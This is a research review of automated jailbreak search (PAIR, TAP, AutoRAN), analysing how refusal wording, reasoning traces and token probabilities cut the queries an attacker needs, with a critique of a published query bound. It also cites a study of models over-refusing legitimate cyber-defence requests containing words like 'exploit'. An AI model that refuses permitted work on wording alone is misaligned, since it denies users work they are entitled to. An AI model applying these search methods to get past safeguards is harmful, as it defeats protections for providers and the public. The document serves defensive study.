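# Refusals as feedback in automated jailbreak search

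## Automated jailbreak search and what a refusal tells it

Companies that offer large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and often add separate filters that block requests or replies. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer despite these safeguards. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) places jailbreaks under "misuse enablement", attacks meant to get around the owner's restrictions on a system's outputs. People found the early jailbreaks by hand. In an automated jailbreak search, a program sends many versions of one forbidden request and uses the replies to choose what to send next.

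Most of the searches relevant here are what *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls direct, black-box and single-turn. Direct means that the user is the attacker and types the request, rather than planting it in a document that the model will later read. Black-box means that the attacker sees only what the system returns. Single-turn means that each attempt has to work as one message, without earlier messages to make the model more likely to comply. A search may run to hundreds of attempts and still be single-turn, because each attempt starts a new conversation.

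Defences have improved, and many systems now combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters, but attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested widely available jailbreaks in weapons-related and cybersecurity domains and found that some systems resisted the families of attack it tried, while others had numerous weaknesses. For the more resistant systems, it is often useful to ask how many attempts a jailbreak takes, which depends partly on what the attacker learns from each failure.

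### The search loop

An automated jailbreak search uses three programs. An attacker model writes a request. The target model, whose safeguards are being tested, replies. A judge, usually another model, scores the reply. If the score doesn't count as a success, the attacker model receives the reply and the score and writes a revised request. Each request sent to the target model counts as one query. The goal is to find a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target model's reply to P.

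That formulation comes from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. PAIR works through a single sequence of attempts, each a revision of the last. The attacker model receives every earlier prompt with its reply and score, while the target model receives only the current prompt.

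*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). At each step, an attacker model writes several variations of a prompt. TAP drops the unpromising ones, sends the rest to the target model, and keeps only the best-scoring prompts for the next step. PAIR is roughly TAP without the branching and pruning. Both designs are three years old, but researchers still use them, especially PAIR, as baselines.

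### Counting successes and queries

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, write it out for a set of m forbidden requests. Let Sᵢ be 1 if the attack on request i ends in a reply that the judge rates harmful, and 0 if it does not. Then

ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ) / m.

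A success on the first query and one that uses the full budget each add one to the sum. Menon and Cheng object that the two are very different for whoever runs the target system, since each additional query gives them another chance to notice the attack and step in. They propose a discounted score, max(0, Sᵢ − c(Kᵢ/N)²), where Kᵢ is the number of queries after the first, N is the most that the attack could have used, and c sets the penalty. In their experiments c is 0.2, so even the slowest success keeps at least 0.8 of its credit. This penalty is so mild that the score would barely reflect a change in feedback that halved the length of a search.

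Queries to success, the number of queries an attack uses before it first succeeds, measures such a change directly, but it means little without the success rate and the query budget. Chao and colleagues average it over successful attacks only. By that figure, PAIR needed 13.7 queries against Anthropic's Claude-1 and 23.7 against OpenAI's GPT-4, although it succeeded on only 3 per cent of requests with Claude-1 and 48 per cent with GPT-4. Claude-1's average is lower because the few attacks that succeeded did so quickly, and the many that failed are not counted.

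The judge's mistakes also affect both measures. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 prompts and replies. They adopted Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, which wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the replies that were not jailbreaks and missed 47 per cent of those that were. When the judge misses a success, the search continues, which lowers the measured success rate or raises the query count.

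### What an attacker can observe

Black-box access varies in several ways, and NIST lists the richness of the returned output as one of them. The least informative output is one-bit feedback, which tells the attacker only whether the system refused or answered. This can be enough for an attack to succeed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated search that got past strong deployed safeguards using only whether a classifier had flagged each query. Richer feedback therefore mainly affects how much effort a search takes.

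The text of a refusal, which may be a stock sentence or a paragraph of reasons, is the next level of feedback above the single bit of whether the model refused. A category label is the level after that. Llama Guard, for example, returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a list of the categories violated. A provider that passes this list on to users shows an attacker which categories an attempt violated. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, can show which considerations came up before the refusal. The last level is token probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. These let an attacker see a refusal becoming less likely from one attempt to the next, even while every reply is still a refusal.

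This order from least to most revealing is rough. For example, a refusal that names the offending phrase reveals more than a label reading "other". *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) reports experiments in which visible reasoning helped attackers more than token probabilities did.

A refusal that gives no reason can still reveal more than one bit. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail that replaces blocked answers with a fixed string. The model's own refusals are worded differently, so anyone who recognises the string can tell from an exact text match which layer refused. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* points out that some current systems reveal this information and could withhold it. A refusal is strictly uniform only if every layer uses the same wording.

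### One request, four refusals

A harmless case shows how the wordings differ. Suppose a pupil asks a school's homework assistant to write a 200-word review of *Emma* for the school magazine, mention how the novel ends, and sign it with the teacher's name. The assistant refuses because of the signature.

| Kind of refusal | Wording | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't help with that." | The request failed, and any part of it could be the cause. |
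| Category | "I can't help with that. Category: honesty." | The length and the ending are probably fine. The cause may be the signature, or the fact that the pupil is not writing the review. |
| Rule | "I can't help with that. I don't write text that goes out under another real person's name." | The signature is the cause, and the same objection will meet any similar request. |
| Element | "I can't help with that because of your teacher's name at the end." | The signature is the cause in this request. How far the objection reaches remains open. |

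Of the last two wordings, the one that states the rule is useful for planning later requests, but the reader has to work out which part of the present request it applies to. The one that names the element shows which part to change, but the reader has to guess the rule behind it. An automated search working on a single request would presumably gain more from knowing the element, while knowing the rule might help more with a long list of related requests.

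How many queries either saves depends on what the reader would have guessed without it. Suppose the request has five parts (the length, the novel, the magazine, the ending and the signature) and one of them caused the refusal. Someone with no idea which one could resend the request with a different part missing each time, and would get an answer after three more queries on average and five at worst. Someone told that it was the signature would need only one, a saving of up to four. But most people would have suspected the signature anyway, so the explanation would save them nothing.

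Real refusals seldom fall neatly into these four kinds. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70 per cent appealed to ethics or harm, 23 per cent were bare (they gave no reason), 6 per cent cited the provider's policy and 1 per cent cited a lack of ability. In a further 2 per cent of all cases, a filter blocked the request before the model could reply, which Li and colleagues call "maximally bare". Much of the bare share came from older models such as GPT-4o, which gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) had also described models as often refusing in a single short sentence with no explanation.

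So refusals now usually give some reason. These figures don't show how precise the reasons are, because Li and colleagues sorted refusals by whether they place responsibility with the model's limits, the provider's rules or the request itself. "That would be harmful" and "that would be harmful because of the third sentence" both count as ethical, though the second would be much more useful to an attacker.

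### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers met a simpler version of this question in earlier work on programs that label pictures. An attack on an image classifier alters a picture slightly so that the program assigns it a wrong label. NIST divides the black-box versions into score-based attacks, which see the classifier's confidence in its labels, and decision-based attacks, which see only the final label. (Other authors call the second kind label-only.)

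In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how many more queries an attack needs when it sees less of a classifier's output. They attacked an ImageNet classifier, a program that sorts photographs into a standard set of classes, and tried each time to make it give a particular wrong label. The median attack took 11,550 queries when it could see the probabilities of all classes, 49,624 when it could see only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million, over two hundred times the first figure, when it could see only the top label. Success rates fell much less, from 99.2 per cent to 93.6 and then 90.

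The attack needs many queries because a bare label stays the same through most small changes to a picture, so it gives no sign of whether a change helped. Ilyas and colleagues queried the classifier on many randomly disturbed copies of each picture and used how reliably the wanted label appeared in place of the score the classifier no longer gave.

The ratio should be treated with some caution because each setting used its own algorithm, and the label-only test covered 100 pictures while the others covered 1,000. Attacks have also come to need fewer queries since then. By 2025, NIST reported that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, although that figure covers several kinds of attack, some easier than forcing a chosen label. How much an attacker loses by seeing less depends on how good the search is, so it would be unwise to assume that the factor of two hundred applies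 to language models.

One-bit feedback corresponds to the label-only setting in the older work, and token probabilities correspond to the score-based setting. An explained refusal, which gives the cause of the failure in words, has no counterpart there. Image classifiers never supplied such explanations, and the numerical methods of 2018 could not have used them, but a language model acting as attacker can.

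### Three sources of information

A search can improve from one attempt to the next because of information in the target model's replies, the judge's scores for those replies, or guesses the attacker model could have made without feedback. An ordinary run of PAIR or TAP mixes all three, so improvement alone doesn't show that the refusals helped.

In PAIR, the judge's scores may differ even when the target model refuses every attempt with the same stock sentence, because the judge reads the prompt along with the reply and may rate one attempt as closer to the goal than another. These differences reflect the judge's assessment of the prompts and contain no information from the target model beyond the refusal itself, though they may still steer the search well if the assessment is sound. When the replies vary, the judge can pick out a partial answer already present in a reply and turn it into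 a score that the attacker model can act on.

The attacker model writes its first request before the target model has replied, so a success on that request doesn't depend on feedback. TAP also does a first round of dropping prompts before sending the rest to the target, which can save queries without needing the target's replies to the dropped prompts. PAIR has its attacker model write a short interpretation of each failure before revising the prompt. If the refusal came without a reason, the attacker model guesses one from what it learned in training about how such models behave. An explained refusal replaces that guess with the target's stated reason, which helps only to the extent that it is better than the guess.

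Chao and colleagues ran PAIR with three attacker models against the same target, using the same judge each time. The open model Mixtral succeeded on 88 per cent of requests with an average of 10.0 queries per success, the smaller Vicuna on 78 per cent with 20.0, and GPT-3.5 on 69 per cent with 28.6. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 did worst partly because of its safety training and partly because it followed the required output format less reliably. Changing only the attacker model nearly tripled the average number of queries per success. A difference that large could easily mask an effect of refusal wording if a comparison also varied the attacker model.

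Two comparisons are needed to measure what disclosure by the target adds to the judge and the attacker model's own guesses. The first compares an adaptive search, which revises its requests based on the replies, with independent retries, which ignore earlier replies. This shows how much feedback of any kind helps. The second keeps the adaptive search, attacker model and judge the same and changes only whether the refusals are bare or explained, which shows how much the explanation helps. Kaneko and Baldwin made a version of the first comparison and also varied what the target disclosed, adding reasoning traces, token probabilities or both to the plain output. None of their four settings changed the wording of a refusal.

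## How much a refusal can reveal, in theory

Information theory offers a way to measure how much more an explained refusal tells an attacker than a bare one. It starts from how unsure the attacker is beforehand. Let T be whatever the attacker wants to know, such as which part of a request caused the refusal, and let p(t) be the probability the attacker gives to each possible answer t. The attacker's uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

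H(T) = Σ p(t) log₂(1/p(t)).

A fact as uncertain as a fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, one with eight equally likely answers has 3 bits, and one the attacker already knows has 0 bits.

A reply Z usually lowers this uncertainty. The average reduction is the mutual information between Z and T,

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z),

where H(T|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the attacker has read the reply. This is the leakage of one query. Kaneko and Baldwin use an equivalent formula, the average of log₂[p(z,t) / (p(z)p(t))], which compares how often a reply and an answer occur together with how often they would coincide if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and nothing leaks.

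Leakage can't exceed the uncertainty in T or the entropy of the reply. One-bit feedback therefore leaks at most 1 bit. Li and colleagues distinguished four kinds of reason, which could carry 2 bits if they were equally common, but at the frequencies they found, the kind alone carries at most about 1.2 bits. A more varied reply doesn't necessarily leak more. For example, a random reference number at the end of a refusal makes each reply different but reveals nothing about the cause of the refusal.

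### Kaneko and Baldwin's lower bound

In October 2025 Kaneko and Baldwin published a theorem about the fewest queries any attacker could need. In their set-up, T is a hidden property of the target model. The attacker chooses each query in the light of earlier replies, and each reply depends on the query, on T and on chance. After N queries the attacker names a value for T and accepts a probability ε of being wrong. If I_max is the leakage of the most revealing query available, the theorem states that

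N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I_max.

On this account, doubling the leakage halves the minimum number of queries. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, presents the result as a tool for providers and suggests that a service revealing more per reply could compensate by allowing fewer queries.

The proof begins with Fano's inequality, a standard result which implies that someone who is rarely wrong about T can't have much uncertainty left. For a yes-or-no fact and an error probability ε of at most one half, the remaining uncertainty is at most the binary entropy

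h(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)).

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the idea with two questions. The first is whether the estimate is right, and its answer has an entropy of h(ε). The second is what the true value is if the estimate is wrong. For a yes-or-no fact, only one other value is possible, so the second question adds no entropy.

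Next, the proof adds up what each reply contributes and concludes that N replies supply at most N × I_max bits. Together with Fano's inequality this gives

h(ε) ≥ H(T) − N × I_max.

Kaneko and Baldwin then wrongly conclude that N × I_max must be at least log₂(1/ε) because h(ε) is less than log₂(1/ε). Replacing h(ε) with this larger quantity gives only N × I_max ≥ H(T) − log₂(1/ε). For a yes-or-no fact and an error below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality rules nothing out. They repeat the mistake in the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

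A simple counterexample shows that the theorem is wrong, as well as its proof. Suppose T is a yes-or-no fact, both answers are equally likely, and one reply reveals T perfectly. That reply leaks 1 bit, and one query is enough for any error tolerance, but the theorem requires log₂(1024) = 10 queries for an error of 1/1024.

The bound fails even if language models give every possible reply some probability, so that no reply is perfectly reliable. Kaneko and Baldwin make this assumption elsewhere in the paper. If the reply is wrong once in 2,048 times, a single query meets the tolerance of 1/1024, but the theorem now requires 11.

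### What survives

Without the faulty step, the same argument gives

N ≥ (H(T) − h(ε)) / I_max.

For the perfect reply, this is (1 − 0.011)/1, which rounds up to one query. The factor log(1/ε) is gone, and the numerator is now roughly the attacker's prior uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no fact never exceeds 1 bit, however small the tolerated error. The inverse dependence on leakage remains, at least as a limit on what an attacker could achieve, and Kaneko and Baldwin report the same relation from their experiments.

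For a property with K equally likely values, such as the text of a hidden instruction, the paper derives a separate, sound bound whose numerator is (1 − ε) log₂K − 1. It then replaces this numerator with log₂(1/ε) wherever the original is at least as large, which is never the case with eight possible values. With a hidden text of 1,000 bits and an error of 1/1024, the replacement is valid but reduces the numerator from 998 to 10, making the bound much weaker.

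The sum over replies has a subtler problem. Kaneko and Baldwin define I_max by what the attacker believes at the start, but beliefs change during an adaptive search, and a query that would have revealed little at first may reveal much more later. Suppose the secret consists of the number of one of 16 boxes and a 40-bit word inside that box. Asking for the number reveals 4 bits. Opening a box at random reveals 2.8 bits on average, because it is usually the wrong box. Someone who asks for the number and then opens that box learns all 44 bits in two queries, but a calculation based on the starting leakages gives a minimum of about 11. Scarlett and Cevher warn about this difficulty in general terms. A safe value for I_max is the most that any query could reveal at any stage of the search.

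### Where the log(1/error) factor belongs

The factor is reasonable when replies are noisy and the attacker has to repeat a question to be sure of the answer. The table compares the two bounds with the number of queries an attacker would actually need to learn a yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely and a tolerated error of 1/1024. It assumes that errors in the replies are independent and that the attacker accepts the majority answer.

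| Share of replies that are right | Leakage per reply | Kaneko and Baldwin's bound | Corrected bound | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1 bit | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 per cent | 0.92 bits | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 90 per cent | 0.53 bits | 19 | 2 | 9 |

The published bound is too high in every row. The corrected bound always holds, but it gets looser as the noise grows because it doesn't account for the repetition.

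Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, worked out, up to constant factors, when each form applies. Their result covers repeated independent samples from one of two distributions that are not too far apart, so it excludes very informative replies. If the tolerated error ε is only modestly lower than guessing would give, the number of samples is proportional to the prior uncertainty divided by the leakage. If ε is much smaller (at most the square of the less likely answer's prior probability), the number is proportional to log(1/ε) divided by the Hellinger divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are.

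Work on adaptive choices also ties log(1/ε) to a divergence. *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026) studies how many trials it takes to find a nearly best option. Telling two possible worlds apart with error at most δ requires observations with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at least log(1/(4δ)). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability in one world and its probability in the other. It has no upper limit, and *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) sets it to infinity when one world can produce an outcome that the other can't. A single decisive reply can therefore meet the requirement however small δ is, even though it leaks only 1 bit about a yes-or-no fact.

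Kaneko and Baldwin run the two quantities together in their second theorem, which is meant to show that an attacker can match the lower bound. The attacker adds up the evidence from each reply and stops when the total favours one answer strongly enough. For equally likely answers, with reply distributions p₀ and p₁, the paper gives the leakage as

½[KL(p₁‖p₀) + KL(p₀‖p₁)].

For a reply that is right 99 per cent of the time this comes to 6.5 bits, which is impossible for a yes-or-no fact. The leakage is really the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

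½[KL(p₁‖m) + KL(p₀‖m)], where m = ½(p₀ + p₁).

The true leakage is measured by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It never exceeds 1 bit, and in this example it is 0.92 bits. An appendix to the paper defines leakage in yet another way, as a single KL divergence. After the correction, the theorem's conclusion that about log₂(1/ε)/I queries are enough on average still holds, because the true leakage is never more than half of either KL divergence, but the claim that no attacker could do better no longer holds.

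### Eight possible causes

Suppose a target model refuses a request that has eight parts. Exactly one part caused the refusal, each is equally likely to be the cause, and the model would answer if the cause were removed. A refusal that names the cause leaks log₂8 = 3 bits. A refusal with no explanation leaks nothing about which part was the cause, so the attacker has to find it by sending further versions of the request with one or more parts left out.

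If the attacker can leave out half of the remaining candidates each time, every reply leaks 1 bit, and the attacker finds the cause among the eight parts in three queries. More generally, Scarlett and Cevher show that identifying one of M possibilities takes about log₂M yes-or-no observations. Leaving out one part at a time takes an average of (1 + 2 + … + 7 + 7)/8, or 4.4 queries, because the cause may turn up on any query from the first to the seventh, and seven failures leave only the eighth part. The first reply leaks only 0.54 bits because the attacker already expected another refusal. Later replies leak more as the list shrinks, reaching 1 bit when two candidates remain.

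A refusal that names the cause therefore saves the attacker three or four queries on average. Even with 1,024 candidates, it would save only ten if the attacker could halve the list with each query. The saving is larger when the attacker can't halve the list, for instance because a request with half its parts missing no longer makes sense.

All this assumes that the attacker has no idea which part is to blame. Suppose instead that the attacker already gives the true cause a probability of 80 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven. The uncertainty is then

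0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(35) ≈ 1.3 bits,

and naming the cause is worth only that much on average. Checking the parts singly, starting with the favourite, takes 1.8 queries instead of 4.4. The average also hides a wide spread. When the favourite is indeed the cause, the explanation adds just 0.3 bits. When it isn't, the explanation supplies 5.1 bits and spares the attacker nearly five queries on average. The attacker gains most from being corrected. An attacker whose list of candidates doesn't include the true cause gains even more, because no amount of testing within the list would find it.

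An explanation can also be wrong. If the target model names the true cause 80 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the other seven at random, an attacker who started with no idea of the cause still has 1.3 bits of uncertainty, so the explanation reveals 1.7 bits instead of 3.

Several parts may be objectionable at once, which makes a bare refusal much harder to interpret. If two of eight parts are objectionable, there are 28 possible pairs, or 4.8 bits of uncertainty. Leaving out any single part still brings a refusal, so one-at-a-time tests reveal nothing. A refusal that names one of the two at random leaks 2 bits and leaves seven candidates for the other. Scarlett and Cevher discuss a related problem, group testing, which began with pooled medical samples, where a positive result shows only that at least one sample in the pool is positive.

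### Identifying an objection and overcoming it

So far the attacker has only been trying to learn why the target model refused. Knowing this is at most a step towards getting a harmful answer from the model.

Kaneko and Baldwin blur this difference by describing T in two ways. In their theorem, T is a fixed hidden property that the attacker estimates. Elsewhere, it is a flag, computed from the reply, that records whether the attack succeeded. An attacker usually learns the flag's value from one reply, but learning that an attempt failed doesn't make the next one succeed.

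Conversely, an attack may succeed even if the attacker learns nothing. Kaneko and Baldwin, and later MBZUAI, state that an attacker needs roughly 1/ε queries when leakage is close to zero. But suppose that each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success and that refusals give no hint about what to try next. The chance of failing every time drops below 1/1024 after 66 attempts, far fewer than the 1,024 that 1/ε gives when ε is 1/1024. The number of queries depends on how often an uninformed attempt works, which leakage doesn't measure. MBZUAI concedes that a high theoretical query count is no protection if the service's moderation classifier is weak.

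Whether a named objection is useful depends on what the target model objects to. In the homework assistant example, the pupil could drop the teacher's signature and still get a review of *Emma*. But if the assistant objected to writing schoolwork for pupils at all, changing the signature, length or ending would not help. The pupil would know exactly why the assistant refused, but it would keep refusing unless the revised request hid or abandoned the aim of getting schoolwork written.

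Many explained refusals are of this second kind. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of the example replies used to train models to refuse, divides these replies into a stock statement of refusal and a rationale that identifies concerns such as illegality, physical harm or ethical risk. These concerns are mostly about the request's purpose or possible consequences, and a well-trained model should still raise them when the wording changes. They may also reveal very little. Someone who asks for help with a fraud knows that fraud is illegal, so a refusal on those grounds confirms what the attacker already assumed.

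Some refusals depend on the wording of a request, whatever the developer intended. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, where all of the requests were legitimate. Models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2 per cent of requests that had the same meaning without such words. The difference remained when users said they were authorised. An explanation naming the word would have helped these users, since they could have replaced it without changing what they wanted. But if rewording lowered the refusal rate to 11.2 per cent, more than a third of the refusals would remain. And because the requests were harmless, the figures don't show how often a model would miss a harmful purpose once the wording changed.

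The same disclosure can help both an honest user and an attacker, and a count of bits doesn't distinguish the two. For this reason, *FORK* (2026), which develops rules for guardrails facing attackers who read every refusal, has a model review past attempts. The model looks for disclosed facts that helped a legitimate task recover and for facts that were unnecessary or exploitable. Its instructions rule out general advice to reveal less.

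How much an explanation shortens a search depends on how hard the cause of the refusal is to overcome once the attacker knows it. Suppose that finding the cause takes 4.4 queries after a bare refusal and none after an explained one, and that every later attempt has the same independent chance of success. If that chance is one in two, the search takes an average of 2 queries with the explanation and 6.4 without it, a saving of about two-thirds. If it is one in a hundred, the averages are 100 and 104.4, a saving of about 4 per cent. If no attempt can succeed, the explanation doesn't shorten the search.

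In theory, explanations should help attackers most against superficial rules, such as a filter that reacts to particular words. This should be especially true when many parts of a request might have triggered the rule and the attacker model is bad at guessing which one did. Explanations should help least when the request is for something plainly forbidden and the target model recognises its purpose however it is phrased.

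## Experiments that hide or reveal the model's reasons

One way to test whether a model's reasons help an attacker is to run the same attack with the reasons visible and then hidden. Two studies have done this with reasoning traces and got very different results. Kaneko and Baldwin found that jailbreaks and two related attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only answers, but a few dozen when it also saw the trace. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRAN*, tested an attack that reads the reasoning behind refusals, and found that hiding that reasoning raised the average number of queries by only about 5 to 15 per cent.

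### Four levels of disclosure

Kaneko and Baldwin ran jailbreaks against seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and two versions of Meta's Llama 4. They also tried to extract hidden instructions from the OLMo and Llama models, and to recover articles they had first made those models unlearn. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with token probabilities, the answer with a reasoning trace, or all three. Each search could use up to 2,000 queries, and a jailbreak counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation service flagged the reply as harmful.

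Two of the attacks, PAIR and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), were adaptive. PAIR gave its attacker model whatever the target model disclosed, including a summary of the token probabilities when they were available. GCG is a numerical search guided by how likely the target is to accept or refuse. For comparison, a non-adaptive attack kept rewording the request without using the target's replies.

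The adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries with answers alone, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with reasoning traces. These round figures come from the paper's abstract, and the rest of the paper doesn't quite match them. The results section reports a roughly tenfold reduction from traces and probabilities together, while the conclusion reports a ten- to hundredfold reduction, from "thousands" of queries to "tens". "Thousands" is hard to reconcile with a cap of 2,000. The paper doesn't report success rates alongside the counts or explain how it treated searches that reached the cap.

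Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line for each model. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for the non-adaptive attack. Extra leakage made much less difference to the non-adaptive attack, as one would expect, because it ignores the model's replies.

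The adaptive slopes may match the predicted inverse relation too closely. According to the text, none of them differed significantly from −1, but the paper's table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. With at least 17 regressions, one value that low is unsurprising. More surprisingly, the lowest p-value among the three kinds of attack on the smallest OLMo model is 0.978. If the true slope were exactly −1 and the tests were sound and independent, all three values would be that high only about once in 100,000 times. The p-values may be mislabeled, or the regressions may overestimate uncertainty. Until this is explained, the close fit is weaker evidence than it appears.

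### What the leakage estimates measure

To estimate leakage, Kaneko and Baldwin trained a network to predict whether a label recording success or failure belonged to a given reply or came from a different one. The network also received any trace or probabilities that accompanied the reply. The better its predictions, the more information the reply carried about the label. They used three standard training objectives, each of which in principle gives a lower bound on the leakage, and kept the highest result. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to push the figure up, though they call this choice conservative.

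A more basic problem is that the label in the jailbreak experiments depends only on the reply. The attacker sees the reply at all four levels of disclosure, so a trace or a set of probabilities can't add any information about the label. Leakage in this sense could rise only if a change in the attack's success rate made the label harder to predict.

Kaneko and Baldwin report that revealing traces or probabilities added about half a bit per query. If an attack succeeds once in 30 queries, the label has only about 0.2 bits of entropy, and it reaches half a bit at about one success in nine. The estimates probably reflect how easily the network could predict the label from each kind of signal, and they don't measure how much an attacker learned about why the target refused.

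The query counts don't depend on these estimates, so the drop from a thousand to a few dozen could still be real. But the four settings may have differed in more than what the attacker saw. GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models produced reasoning traces because the researchers asked them to think step by step. If the answer-only searches left out that instruction, the targets received slightly different requests, and the instruction may have changed how often they complied. The nearly flat non-adaptive slopes suggest that any change was small, because it would have sped up the non-adaptive attack too.

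GCG had a different handicap when token probabilities were hidden. It estimated them from repeated samples of the target's output, which presumably used up queries. Some of the gain from disclosing probabilities would then come from getting the same numbers with fewer queries, much as in the older attacks on image classifiers. An explained refusal contains no such numbers, so it doesn't save queries in this way.

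The researchers also made the targets' replies less random. They lowered the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, from 1.0 to 0.3, and in a separate test they narrowed the range of words the model could choose from. Attacks then needed more queries, which Kaneko and Baldwin attribute to lower leakage. But a less random target is less likely to answer a forbidden request by chance, so even an attacker who learned nothing from the replies might have needed more queries.

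### Hiding the reasoning behind refusals

Liang and colleagues tested commercial reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 50 forbidden requests each from the AdvBench and HarmBench collections and 54 from StrongREJECT. The attack had up to ten attempts per request, each in a new conversation.

After a failed attempt, the attack's next step depended on the target's reply. If the target refused and the service showed the target's reasoning, the attacker model used that reasoning to revise the request. If the refusal came without reasoning, the attack started over with a new request, so hiding the reasoning made it start over after every refusal. If the target answered but the judge found the answer too weak, the attacker model used the answer to revise the request.

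The researchers made this comparison for o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two more resistant models. The table's last column leaves out the first query, which feedback can't affect.

| Requests | Target model | Success, reasoning shown | Success, reasoning hidden | Average queries, shown | Average queries, hidden | Rise in all queries | Rise in queries after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
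| AdvBench | o4-mini | 100% | 96% | 1.70 | 1.86 | 9% | 23% |
| AdvBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 92% | 1.68 | 1.93 | 15% | 37% |
| StrongREJECT | o4-mini | 96.3% | 94.4% | 1.35 | 1.42 | 5% | 20% |
| StrongREJECT | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 90.7% | 1.56 | 1.76 | 13% | 36% |
| HarmBench | o4-mini | 100% | 96% | 1.60 | 1.82 | 14% | 37% |
| HarmBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 86% | 1.76 | 1.98 | 13% | 29% |

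Hiding the reasoning lowered success by a small amount, between 2 and 6 percentage points, and those differences rest on very few requests. In a set of 50, 4 points is two requests. If hiding the reasoning had no effect and two of 100 attacks failed, both failures would occur in the same condition about half the time. Across all six rows, there were 12 fewer successes, out of 308, when the reasoning was hidden. Success fell in every row, which makes a real effect more likely, but the two models faced the same requests, so their results aren't fully independent evidence.

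Liang and colleagues also checked how much the success rate varies between runs. They drew a second random set of 50 requests from each collection and attacked o4-mini again with its reasoning visible. For HarmBench, they report an average of 97.0 per cent across the two runs with a standard deviation of 1.41, so one run scored 96 per cent and the other 98. The lower score is the same as the result with the reasoning hidden. Neither run scored the 100 per cent that the ablation reports for visible reasoning, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

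The query counts were steadier. In the same check, o4-mini's average differed by only a few hundredths of a query between runs, while hiding the reasoning raised that average by 0.07 to 0.22. Two runs are too few to measure ordinary variation well, but the rise in queries seems better supported than the fall in success.

That rise may also be too low, because Liang and colleagues, like Chao and colleagues, averaged queries over successful attacks only, which left out the additional failures. On HarmBench, o4-mini had two more failures when its reasoning was hidden. If both used all ten attempts and their queries are included, the average goes from 1.60 queries per success to about 2.24, a rise of 40 per cent instead of 14.

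It is unclear whether those two requests used all ten attempts, because the experiment had two judges. The attacker model judged replies during the search and determined when to stop, while GPT-4o graded the final replies for the success rates in the table. With the reasoning visible, the attacker model counted every attack as a success, so the failures in that column are all replies that it accepted and GPT-4o rejected. Some of the extra failures with the reasoning hidden may also be disagreements about the quality of an answer. The choice of judge can change the success rate much more than hiding the reasoning did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HarmBench, GPT-4o accepted 92 per cent of the replies and Llama Guard only 66 per cent.

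### Little left for feedback to improve

Most of the attacks succeeded before there was any feedback to use. Against o4-mini, the first attempt worked for 38 of the 50 AdvBench requests, 42 of the 54 from StrongREJECT and 31 of the 50 from HarmBench. Against o3, nearly every attack needed only one query. Hiding the reasoning cut success against o4-mini on AdvBench to 96 per cent, while removing the part of the attack that shapes the request before the target replies cut it to 12 per cent.

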